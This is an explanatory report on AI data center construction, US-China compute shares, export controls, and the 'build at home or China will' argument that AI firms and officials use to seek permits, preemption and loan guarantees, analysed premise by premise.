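# Build AI at Home or Leave It to China: The Argument, Its Use in Seeking Government Support, and the Public Response

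## AI data centers: what they are, where they stand and who pays for them

"Build AI at home or leave it to China" sums up the argument that if the United States does not build the data centers behind advanced artificial intelligence on its own soil, China will gain control of the technology. AI companies, US officials and commentators make different versions of this argument, and they have used it to ask the government for faster permits, weaker state rules, tax credits and loan guarantees. Companies are building data centers at a record pace, mostly with private money, and many Americans do not want them near their homes.

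### What a data center contains

A data center is a building or group of buildings full of computers that people use remotely. Companies have run them for decades to host websites and store files. AI data centers differ from older ones mainly in their chips. *The Weakest Link*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes sites with tens of thousands of linked chips, a continuous supply of electricity and extensive cooling.

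Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. A single GPU costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a primer from the research organisation Epoch AI. Chips from the US company Nvidia provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, or "compute", and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, whoever designed it.

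Technicians mount the chips in servers, stack the servers in racks and join the racks with fast cables, so that thousands of chips can work on one job. Nearly all the electricity they use becomes heat, and the newest chips need liquid cooling. A substation connects the site to the grid. The chips usually arrive last, when the building is almost ready, and make up most of the cost. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that operators replace the chips every three to six years. It cites an investment firm's estimate that the yearly loss of value on this equipment is about seven times the electricity bill.

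Builders state the size of a site in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts) of electric power. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The power supply limits how many chips a site can run, and it changes more slowly than the chips do. In December 2025 OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ran an estimated 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips on a little over 200 MW, or about two kilowatts per chip. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study by researchers at Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects that if past trends continue, the leading system of 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 GW.

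Two sites with the same power supply can do very different amounts of work, so researchers also count in H100-equivalents. As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, they divide a chip's peak calculations per second by those of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW. Epoch AI counts a GB200 as roughly two and a half H100s, which would give Abilene about 250,000 H100-equivalents on only slightly more power. Peak speed is a rough guide, because memory and the links between chips also affect how fast a large model runs.

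The chips do two jobs, training and inference. To train a model, a developer runs vast amounts of text, images and other data through it while software repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers to improve its outputs. A large training run uses many thousands of chips for weeks or months, and developers want those chips close together because they constantly exchange results. Inference means running the finished model, as happens each time someone asks a chatbot a question or gives an AI agent a task. Each request needs few chips, and the operator can send it to any site with spare capacity. A 100 MW site is large, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider it too small to train the leading models. According to S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026), inference should eventually bring in more revenue than training, but it is also expensive.

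### Who builds, who rents and who lends

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The industry calls these companies hyperscalers. Google alone has about a quarter of the world total.

Leading AI developers mostly rent their computing power. Most do not own the chips they use, according to *AI Chip Owners*, Epoch AI's database of who has bought the chips. These developers also do not use most of the existing AI compute. Epoch AI found that much of it goes to other customers and purposes, although the share used by OpenAI and Anthropic is growing.

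Several firms can stand between the owner of a building and the AI developer who uses it. In the plan for Abilene that Epoch AI recorded in 2025, which involved the specialised builder Crusoe, Oracle was to lease the computing cluster and sublease it to Microsoft, which was to rent it to OpenAI. Each firm in such a chain depends on rent from the next, so if the developer at the end cannot pay, the loss passes back up the chain towards whoever financed the site.

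The hyperscalers have paid for much of their building with profits from their other businesses and, more recently, with bonds. Specialised builders have no other large business to fund construction, so they borrow more heavily, often using the chips and a customer's promise to rent them as collateral. The lenders include banks and private credit funds. These funds collect money from pension funds, insurers and wealthy investors and lend it directly to companies. Borrowers often have to arrange the money before construction starts. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that interest then builds up during any delay, and that a long delay can force a renegotiation or end the deal. Loan guarantees, under which a government repays the lender if the borrower does not, would move part of this risk to taxpayers.

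### How much they spend

In June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that the largest US technology companies would spend about $670 billion that year, or about 2 percent of US economic output. They expected companies and governments worldwide to spend almost $1 trillion on data centers.

The American figure has since gone up. By the end of October, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expected to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of the companies' own forecasts. Amazon planned $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. In the third quarter the four spent over $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Microsoft had cut its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual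 and consensus)* gives higher figures of $241 billion for 2024, $416 billion for 2025 and $777 billion for 2026, with a forecast of about $1.1 trillion for 2027.

These totals are only a rough measure of AI building in the United States. They include all of the companies' capital spending worldwide, even on Amazon's warehouses, but leave out what the companies have promised to pay later. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) reported that Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have commitments of more than $3 trillion for leases, buildings, energy and equipment, some of them running for decades.

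It is still unclear whether the investment will pay off. In March 2026, S&P Global wrote that market analysts could not yet connect it to appreciable returns, even though demand for AI capacity exceeded supply. Chang (2026) reported in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* that investors were still waiting for returns in November.

Chinese companies spend far less than American ones. Alibaba, one of the biggest in China, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to Brookings's *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

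### Where the compute is

About 75 percent of the world's AI compute is in the United States and 15 percent is in China, according to 2025 figures from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. The paper adds up the performance of the large AI systems its researchers could identify. The European Union has less than 5 percent, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

A newer estimate tracks chips instead of buildings. Almost all advanced AI chips go through packaging, a late step in manufacturing, in Taiwan, so customs records can show where they go next. Using this method, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to *US Holds More Than 70 Percent of Global AI Compute*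 (Ho, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site. China's share is about 18 percent by number of chips, since it relies more on less powerful ones.

The 15 percent and 10 percent estimates count different things, so the drop between them does not mean that China lost a third of its share in a year. Other recent figures are close to the newer estimate. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China at around 11 percent measured in gigawatts, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at nine to one. China also had only three of the 60 or so biggest AI data centers running or under construction in July 2026, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). Horinger has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

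All such estimates have gaps, and several of them concern China:

- Chinese systems are hard to find. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese numbers in Epoch's data as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and China discloses little.
- Smugglers bring in chips that no official record shows. Epoch AI's middle estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, about a third of all the compute in China, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.
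- A delivered chip may sit for some time before anyone installs it, and the counts omit smaller chip designers, as Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* acknowledges.
- Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. That compute counts towards the country where the chips are.

Even the highest smuggling estimate would not change the order of the countries. If the middle estimate is a third of China's compute, China has about 2 million H100-equivalents in total. The highest estimate would raise that to about 3 million, compared with a world total that Stanford HAI puts at 17.1 million. Rented chips are a harder problem for using these shares to measure power, because the people who use a chip can be in a different country from the one that hosts it.

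The figures also go out of date quickly, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Recent purchases therefore make up much of any country's total.

### What US export controls restrict

Export controls are one reason for China's small share. Since 2022 the US government has required a license to sell the most capable AI chips, and the machines for making them, to China and some other countries, and it has mostly refused licenses for China. Nvidia designed weaker chips for Chinese customers, including the H20. Washington then tightened the rules on the H20 too, Nvidia's official exports to China paused, and Huawei became the leading source of AI compute there, at least on paper specifications. Nvidia later prepared to export the stronger H200, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.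 The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI also notes that the controls do not generally stop a Chinese company from renting advanced chips in a data center abroad, provided that the company is not on a sanctions list and does not use the chips for a forbidden purpose.

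### Power, permits and local consent

American companies can buy the chips, although demand still exceeds supply. Getting enough electricity to run them is harder. The International Energy Agency expects the power demand of AI data centers to double by 2030 and sees power grids as a tighter limit than chips (Morales, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, 2026). New power lines, substations and plants take years to build. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical large US project needs about 24 months from approval to running chips, an interval they call time to power, which excludes earlier planning and land permits. Rather than wait for the grid, many developers plan to generate their own electricity, mostly from gas. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of gas capacity planned for this purpose. Plans on that scale exceed what anyone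 has built so far, and some of the projects will surely never be built.

A developer also needs permission. Depending on the place, that can mean zoning approval from a town or county, state permits for the turbines' exhaust and the water supply, and an agreement with the local utility. Any of these can delay a project that already has its money and chips, and the officials who decide often answer to the people who will live beside it. In a March 2026 Gallup survey, 71 percent of US adults opposed an AI data center in their area. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* lists this result next to a map of contested and cancelled projects. In August, VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The data center era that's reshaping America* that nothing was driving more new investment or political volatility in the United States.

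## The argument for building at home, step by step

The argument for building at home combines several claims, any of which can be true while the others are false. Speakers often present evidence for one as if it supported them all.

### Five premises

Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

- Stakes: the country with the most AI compute gains decisive power.
- Control: a country controls AI by having the data centers on its own soil.
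- Displacement: China, or someone building for China, will build what the United States does not.
- Shortfall: without government help, private builders will build too little or too slowly.
- Remedy: the help that the speaker asks for would close the shortfall at an acceptable cost.

The conclusion is that the government should give that help. Most requests depend on only some of the premises.

| Request | What it has to assume | What it can do without |
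|---|---|---|
| Faster permits | Approvals delay projects (shortfall), and a shorter review would do little harm (remedy) | Any claim about credit. It also needs no claim about China if jobs and tax revenue justify the change |
| Federal override of state AI laws | AI decides national power (stakes), state laws slow American developers (shortfall), and removing them is worth the lost protection (remedy) | Control and displacement, because most of these laws govern AI models and not the location of buildings |
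| Keeping the most capable AI out of foreign data centers | Stakes and control | Shortfall and displacement |
| Loan guarantees for data centers | All five | Nothing |

Loan guarantees are the hardest form of support for the argument to justify. Taxpayers would take on losses that investors now bear, so they need a public benefit in return, which the stakes premise supplies. For the argument to hold, that benefit must depend on the building being in the United States, and China must gain if nobody builds it there. Lenders must also be refusing to fund projects worth building, or charging too much to fund them. Finally, the guarantee must lead to new construction that is worth more than it costs. Supporters could defend a guarantee on other grounds, such as regional jobs, but that defense would not rely on rivalry with China.

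The meaning of the shortfall premise also changes from one request to the next. Proof that a grid connection takes five years supports a request for faster connections but not one for a loan guarantee, because cheaper credit does not shorten the wait.

A request that rests on more premises is also less likely to be sound. Suppose a reader thinks each premise is 80 percent likely to be true and treats them as independent. A request that rests on two premises then has a 64 percent chance of being sound, and one that rests on all five has a 33 percent chance. Real premises are not fully independent, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

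### How the argument developed

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an early and unusually full version of the argument in June 2024. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he projected that the largest training site would need about 1 GW of power in 2026, 10 GW in 2028 and 100 GW in 2030, the last being more than a fifth of US electricity production. He expected such sites to produce AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do (artificial general intelligence, or AGI), and later systems far beyond human ability. He compared making chips abroad to having uranium deposits abroad, and putting the data center abroad to building and storing the nuclear weapons themselves there.

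Aschenbrenner thus stated the stakes and control premises outright, although he also accepted "close democratic allies" as hosts. The rival sites he had in mind were in the Middle East, where autocratic governments were offering developers power and money. China entered his argument indirectly, because thieves might steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from a foreign site and pass them to China. He described a lack of electricity and of permission to build, and proposed natural gas, exemptions from environmental review and wider federal powers over land and transmission lines. He wrote that willingness to spend did not seem to be the binding constraint, which implies that there was no funding gap for a loan guarantee to fill.

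A month later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the argument to a general audience in a Washington Post article, *Who will control the future of AI?* He described two possible futures, one led by the United States and its allies and the other by authoritarian states, and wrote that there was "no third option". If these are the only two possible outcomes, the displacement premise follows, but Altman gave no evidence that they are.

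He was less strict than Aschenbrenner about where AI infrastructure should be located. He expected countries around the world to have their own data centers, and thought only some chips, data and code might have to stay in the United States. He wanted policymakers to work with companies to build far more data centers and power plants, but did not say who would bear the losses if a project failed. He also called for continued dialogue with China on AI safety, which later versions of the argument mostly leave out.

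In January 2025 OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank said in *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) that a new company intended to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure over four years, beginning with $100 billion immediately. They promised American leadership in AI and a "strategic capability" for national security, but did not mention China or ask the government for anything. A plan to raise that much privately is also evidence against a shortage of private money. One of the four initial funders was MGX, which Goldman (2025) identified as an Emirati AI investor. Aschenbrenner had warned against being tempted by Middle Eastern money as well as Middle Eastern sites.

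Seven weeks later, OpenAI asked for a great deal in a submission to the White House. Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, wrote that hundreds of billions of dollars were waiting to be invested in AI infrastructure and would "flow to projects backed and shaped by the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party, unless the United States moved fast. This is the plainest statement of the displacement premise in these early texts. Lehane named no investor who was choosing between an American project and a Chinese one.

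Lehane's proposed remedies included government guarantees, purchase commitments, tax credits and loans, along with faster permits and federal override of state AI laws. The submission's argument therefore depends on all five premises, and the weak one is that there is a shortfall. Lehane wrote that raising capital was hardest for "newcomers" who had to compete with the hyperscalers' "vast resources". But newcomers' trouble borrowing is a national problem only if the hyperscalers would not build the same capacity themselves. He also applied the rivalry with China to copyright, arguing that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted works and American ones could not.

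In July 2025 the Trump administration adopted the stakes premise as policy. *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) opens by claiming that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. An ecosystem can include foreign customers as well as domestic buildings. In the plan's summary, the White House called for faster permits and a larger grid, and for exports of American hardware and AI systems to allies. It said that the United States already led in data center construction, but that the slow growth of American energy capacity threatened that lead.

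The same month, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave the most detailed account of the expected power shortfall. *Build AI in America* (2025) estimates that the US AI sector will need at least 50 GW by 2028. A gigawatt-scale site can take two years to build, so Anthropic calculated that developers needed their approvals by 2026. Yet connecting a new power plant to the grid typically takes four to six years, and new transmission lines have taken more than ten on average. Anthropic asked for access to federal land, faster environmental reviews and, as a last resort, orders requiring utilities to connect AI sites.

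Anthropic did propose loan guarantees, but for nuclear power and for companies that make transformers and circuit breakers. It said those manufacturers hesitate to expand because they fear that AI's demand for power might fade. An outsider can check this by asking the manufacturers or looking at their order books. In its comments on the White House plan, Anthropic also warned that developers might have to move operations overseas, where adversaries could get at sensitive technology. As in Aschenbrenner's version, the data center goes to a third country and China benefits from weak security there.

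In September OpenAI shifted the emphasis to electricity and chips. OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) contrasts China's rapid construction of power plants with America's slow growth, which the company calls the "electron gap". OpenAI also asks for loan guarantees to help AI companies buy American-made chips, arguing that chip factories need to know they will have buyers. Earlier in the document, OpenAI writes that free societies build infrastructure because people want it, and that ChatGPT's rapid growth justifies the investment. Demand could justify the investment and guarantees could still be needed if lenders and factory owners distrust forecasts that OpenAI believes, but OpenAI offers no evidence that they do.

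By 2026 writers were using the argument against people who wanted to stop data center construction. The economist Vance Ginn's Washington Examiner article, *Build the cloud here, or China will there* (2026), rests almost entirely on displacement, the claim that Americans who obstruct data centers shift the future to China rather than freeze it. Ginn cited news reports that Beijing was urging companies to adopt AI and that Chinese state media had influenced chatbots' answers. These reports concern China's ambitions and influence, not whether a cancelled project in Ohio leads to a new one in China. Ginn's requests are modest, however. He wanted faster permits, no moratoria (temporary bans on new data centers), and for companies to pay the full price of their power and water.

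That summer the advocacy group Independent Women added better evidence of China's plans, a national computing program of about $295 billion over five years. Beijing had reportedly moved up its completion date from 2030 to 2028. The total is about 40 percent of what four American companies expect to spend in 2026 alone. The group also endorsed the claim that a state with a moratorium loses investment to another "state or country". Those outcomes are very different, because if a developer moves a project from New York to Texas, New York loses the investment but the United States keeps it.

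### Build here, build faster or sell abroad

Speakers attach "or China will" to three demands. "Build here" is about location, and the United States could fall short even if American companies built many data centers in other countries. "Build faster" is about quantity, so a site in Norway or Abu Dhabi might count as much as one in Texas. "Sell abroad" is about whose chips and models the rest of the world uses, and the buyer may even be Chinese.

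Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has made the best-known case for selling chips to China. He called US export controls "a failure" in May 2025, according to Fortune (2025), which reported that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent. Advisor Perspectives (2025) quoted him urging Washington to spread American AI as fast as possible, "because if we don't, the competition will come". He said that half of the world's AI developers are in China and that he wanted them to work on Nvidia's technology. GamesBeat reported that he told investors that whichever platform wins the developers "wins AI". On this view, a US ban on chip sales gives Huawei customers and experience it can later use to compete everywhere else.

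Huang's argument depends on a different stakes premise, that power comes from market share. It also conflicts with the control premise, because chips sold to China are on Chinese soil and under Chinese law. Anyone who thinks power comes from having the most compute at home should oppose the sales. Anthropic does, and it asked for strict export controls in its comments on the White House plan. Nvidia and Anthropic both warn of losing to China, but they have asked the government for opposite policies on chip sales.

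Some of Huang's factual claims are stronger than others. Huang is right that Huawei took the lead in China when Nvidia's official exports paused. But he has also said that China already has "all the chips they need" (Fox Business, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*), which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's low forecast for Huawei's output. It also fits poorly with his own estimate, reported by Fortune (2025), that the Chinese market would soon be worth $50 billion a year, because customers with all the chips they needed would not be such a large market for Nvidia.

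Data centers in the Gulf divide people in a similar way. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that Middle Eastern countries were courting AI companies with cheap power and huge investments, and used this to argue for special data center zones in the United States. OpenAI has treated the region as a possible partner. According to S&P Global (2025), Altman said in February 2024 that he was in talks with the government of the United Arab Emirates and others to raise $5–7 trillion for chip production. OpenAI later proposed an alliance to compete with China that could grow to include Middle Eastern countries, according to *OpenAI Says US Allies Should Partner on AI to Compete With China*, from the news digest OODA Loop.

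The case for building in the Gulf resembles Huang's. OpenAI argued in *Electrons Are Destiny* that authoritarian countries are already exporting AI systems, and that buyers will be locked in unless democracies offer an alternative. By that reasoning, an American-backed data center in the Gulf would keep a Chinese one out. Aschenbrenner argued that the same data center would put America's most important technology at the mercy of a dictator, who could seize it or merely threaten to.

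The choice between these policies depends on the control premise. If physical location gives control, Gulf sites are dangerous and chip sales to China are worse. If ownership, software or the power to withhold future chips gives control, American companies can safely build in many countries, and the case for any particular site in the United States weakens. A middle position would be to train the most capable models at home and run finished models abroad. Altman's 2024 article suggests something like this. But this position supports building only some data centers in the United States, while the public argument usually covers all of them.

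### What the speaker stands to gain

Most of the people who make these arguments would profit from winning them. Nvidia sells chips, and it took a $5.5 billion charge when Washington restricted its sales to China. OpenAI needs electricity and capital. Anthropic also needs electricity, and the export controls it favors hold back its Chinese competitors. Aschenbrenner ended his chapter by hinting that chip companies' shares were still far too cheap. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* describes an undertone in Altman's article that the government should trust the AI industry to regulate itself.

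None of this makes a claim false. Aschenbrenner forecast that power would hold back AI more than chips would, and in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his predictions, Dubach finds that this later became the industry consensus. Interested parties are also often the best informed. Few outsiders could have estimated the power needs of a 2028 training run as well as Anthropic.

A listener learns less from the fact that someone makes a claim when that person stands to gain from it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI companies need federal credit, and expects a company to say they need it 95 percent of the time if that is true and 90 percent of the time if it is false. Hearing the company say it should then raise the reader's estimate to only about 51 percent. Any larger change has to come from evidence that the company does not control, such as loan terms, customs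 records or the queue for grid connections.

Statements that weaken the speaker's request are more informative, because the speaker had a reason to leave them out. One example is Lehane's remark about the hyperscalers' vast resources. Another is in OpenAI's *Seizing the AI opportunity* (2025), where the company asked for federal action on power and also reported that its Stargate program was ahead of schedule. Spending is also informative, because a company that puts its own money into American sites shows that it expects them to be profitable. That expectation supports its forecasts of demand but weakens its case for government help.

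### The missile gap

American officials have misjudged a rival's buildup before. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested a long-range missile and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A panel of advisers warned President Eisenhower that the United States could soon be vulnerable to a Soviet missile attack. The next year US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting about his factories. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

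Photographs from American spy satellites largely settled the question. In September 1961 US intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, and the true number was probably about four. The gap was in America's favor, but the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967.

Two parts of this history apply to the AI argument. The early estimates described what Soviet factories could produce at full effort, but politicians repeated them as forecasts. People could make the same mistake with the displacement premise by assuming that because China can build power plants, it will use them to run AI chips. The estimates also reflected the interests of the people who made them. The Air Force, which wanted more long-range missiles, gave the highest figures for Soviet forces, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave much lower ones.

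The evidence is better now than it was in 1958, when analysts had almost no view of Soviet missile sites. Today's researchers can photograph data centers from space and follow chips through customs records. But advocates of building at home mostly accept that the United States is ahead and predict that it will lose the lead, and photographs taken now cannot refute a prediction about 2030. China's new power plants are also real, unlike most of the missiles in the 1958 estimate. The earlier false alarm does not show that the current warning is false, but it is a good reason to ask what exactly someone has counted.

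### The charge that the race is a pretext

Some critics reject the whole argument. In *The AI Race With China Is a Lie Told by Big Tech* (2026), republished by the blog Naked Capitalism, Mitch Jones of the environmental group Food & Water Watch argues that the two countries are not in a race because they have "different finish lines". American companies are pursuing AGI, he writes, while China concentrates on robots and other products with AI inside them, which need less computing power. Jones concludes that the United States does not need giant data centers to "beat China", and that technology companies use the idea to override communities.

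Jones concedes that Chinese language models are catching up with American ones, and writes that the latest Chinese model outperforms them. He takes this as proof that China can make strong models without aiming at AGI. If he is right, this weakens the stakes premise, because a country with about a tenth of the world's AI compute would be matching the leader. But it also weakens his own case, because the two countries would be competing directly in the systems that American data centers train and run. Rivals can also threaten each other without sharing a goal, since a government that wants AI mainly for factories can still use a capable model for espionage or cyberattacks.

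A stronger criticism is that the companies would probably keep making the same requests if China stopped competing. OpenAI would still need electricity and money, Nvidia would still want customers, and developers would still dislike slow permits. Companies have also cited the rivalry to support looser copyright rules, weaker state laws, and both more and fewer exports, so it gives little guidance on which requests to grant.

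The reply is that a reason can be good even when it is not the speaker's real motive. Shipbuilders have long profited from warnings about foreign navies, but some of those navies were dangerous. An official deciding on a request should set the motive aside and ask how strong the case is without the claims about China. Permit reform can still be justified by jobs, tax revenue and the value of the services. The case for a loan guarantee to a company that already attracts private investors is much weaker without those claims, so they need much better evidence.

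## Whether computing power on home soil gives a country control

The claim that computing power decides national power needs to be tested separately from the claim that a country controls the computing power on its soil. Even if the first is true, whoever owns the hardware or supplies its chips could still have most of the control, wherever it is located.

### How compute could become power

Phillips-Robins and colleagues make one of the most careful cases for the stakes premise. AI needs talent, data and computing power, and they argue that governments have the most influence over computing power. A data center produces value as soon as it runs, while training a new generation of researchers takes many years. Chips are also physical objects from a handful of suppliers, so governments can track them and influence who gets them.

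Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect compute to bring several kinds of power. A military that trains and runs its own models at home does not depend on a foreign provider that could slow or cut off the service in a crisis. Companies with plenty of compute can use AI in drug discovery, logistics and software, and their work attracts more researchers. If AI moves income from workers to companies, a country that hosts none of this activity may lose tax revenue. Host countries also get a say in which safety tests a model must pass and what people may use it for. Rulers have always needed workers and soldiers, who might turn against them. AI could replace some of those workers and make surveillance cheaper, so Phillips-Robins and colleagues fear that a Chinese lead would strengthen dictatorship in China and abroad.

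Most of these arguments show that having too little compute is dangerous, not that having the most is decisive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare countries that host AI with the oil exporters of OPEC, and think that even a single-digit percentage of world supply would give a country leverage if it could credibly take that share offline. If they are right, many countries could have leverage at once, and the leader's margin would matter less.

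The claim that the leader gains decisive power needs further assumptions. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the claim to three ideas that became popular in US policy circles under President Biden: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how the leader might gain such dominance. AI would help design better AI and chips, each generation would speed up the next, and a small lead could quickly become a huge one.

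Rendall and his co-authors also report doubts. The political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear powers could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even a superhuman AI would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to erase any lead, or point out that new ideas still have to go through procurement and production. Nobody has yet seen a lead in AI turn into dominance, so the evidence for this version of the premise consists of forecasts. Some officials who talk about winning the race do not accept those forecasts. According to Transformer, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction.

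### Owning compute or using it well

If AI is more like electricity than like a nuclear weapon, the country that uses it best may gain more than the country with the most chips. Chinese planners tend to see it this way. Transformer reports that China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. It also reports that the government's most comprehensive AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on spreading AI through industry and does not mention AGI. Some in the Trump administration also define success by use. David Sacks, its former AI czar, said that winning means the world runs on American technology.

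Analysts outside government make similar points. Rhodium Group argues in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* that policymakers have focused on chips, cloud services and models and also need to consider industrial capacity. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, finds that for countries behind the frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than controlling it.

Adoption still requires compute, because every use of a model runs on chips. A country can rent those chips, but then it risks losing access in a crisis. Compute therefore still matters under the adoption argument, even though that argument weakens the claim that whoever has the most compute wins.

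### What a large lead in compute has bought

The United States has roughly seven times as much AI compute as China. If compute alone determined the quality of a country's models, American models should be far ahead. Chris McGuire, a guest in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, calls total computing power the key factor in the competition over AI hardware, but says large numbers of weaker chips can substitute for better ones only to a point.

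The best closed models, which companies sell only as a service, have a short measured lead over the best "open-weight" models, which anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten each open-weight model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

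The lag depends partly on when it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, and it grew by a day each day after that. An average varies less. Using its own index, Epoch AI puts the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months.

The true gap may be larger, for two reasons. First, developers can tune a model to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions. Second, American companies have unreleased models, and Raschka notes that these may have reached the same scores earlier. Still, even a ten-month lead is small given a sevenfold advantage in compute.

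Moonshot has far fewer chips than Amazon but produced a better open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind the closed leaders, almost twice as far as Moonshot's Kimi, though Amazon may have put less effort into its model.

The American lead could matter more than its length of three or four months suggests, because compute also determines how many copies of a model a country can run. If both countries had equally good models that needed the same amount of compute, the United States could run about seven times as many AI agents on research, cyber defense or office work. The lead could also grow. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, and treats the long-run gap as an economic question, because revenue pays for further investment. Meanwhile, low prices help Moonshot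 win customers. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot charges half as much for Kimi as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5, the only model that scored higher on another widely used index when Kimi came out.

### How much copying explains

Chinese developers may have kept up partly by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer can collect these by sending the stronger model many questions. In the two months before Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared, US security agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI stepped up their efforts against Chinese distillation. Few new Chinese models attracted attention during that time, and critics took this as proof that the earlier ones had depended on copying.

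The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) rejects that conclusion in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. He reports that Moonshot credits its previous model, Kimi K3, to its own technical advances, including a new way of adjusting the model's weights during training. He also argues that K3.1 Pro disproves the claim that Chinese models rely entirely on distillation, because Moonshot improved its model after the American companies had strengthened their defenses. Raschka's figures fit this account, since Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out and K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind. If copying were the main reason for Moonshot's progress, stronger defenses should have widened the gap.

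That evidence does not rule out a large role for copying. Moonshot could have collected outputs before the defenses improved or found a way around them, and a new training method is not evidence of where the training data came from. Moonshot also has an obvious reason to play down copying. The evidence supports, at most, the conclusion that distillation helped by an unknown amount and was not the only cause.

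Either explanation is a problem for the argument for building. If Moonshot caught up through its own ideas, a large lead in computing power gives only a short lead in models. If it caught up by copying, new American data centers will help produce better models for others to copy, and protecting the models would do more for the American lead than adding data centers.

### Five kinds of control

A country can "control" AI in several senses. Researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities, in a paper that circulates in Chinese as *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), ask how much compute is on a country's territory, which country's companies own it, and which country's companies supply the chips. For the argument about China, it also matters who can protect the site from attack and who has a copy of the trained model.

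| Kind of control | Who has it | Does building at home secure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal jurisdiction | The host country, and often the operator's home country as well | Yes, although a foreign operator may also have to obey its own government |
| Ownership | The companies that own the building and the chips | No, unless the law limits foreign ownership |
| Physical security | Whoever guards the site and defends the territory around it | Mostly, if the country is safe from attack |
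| Chip supply | The countries that design chips, make them and build the machines for making them | No |
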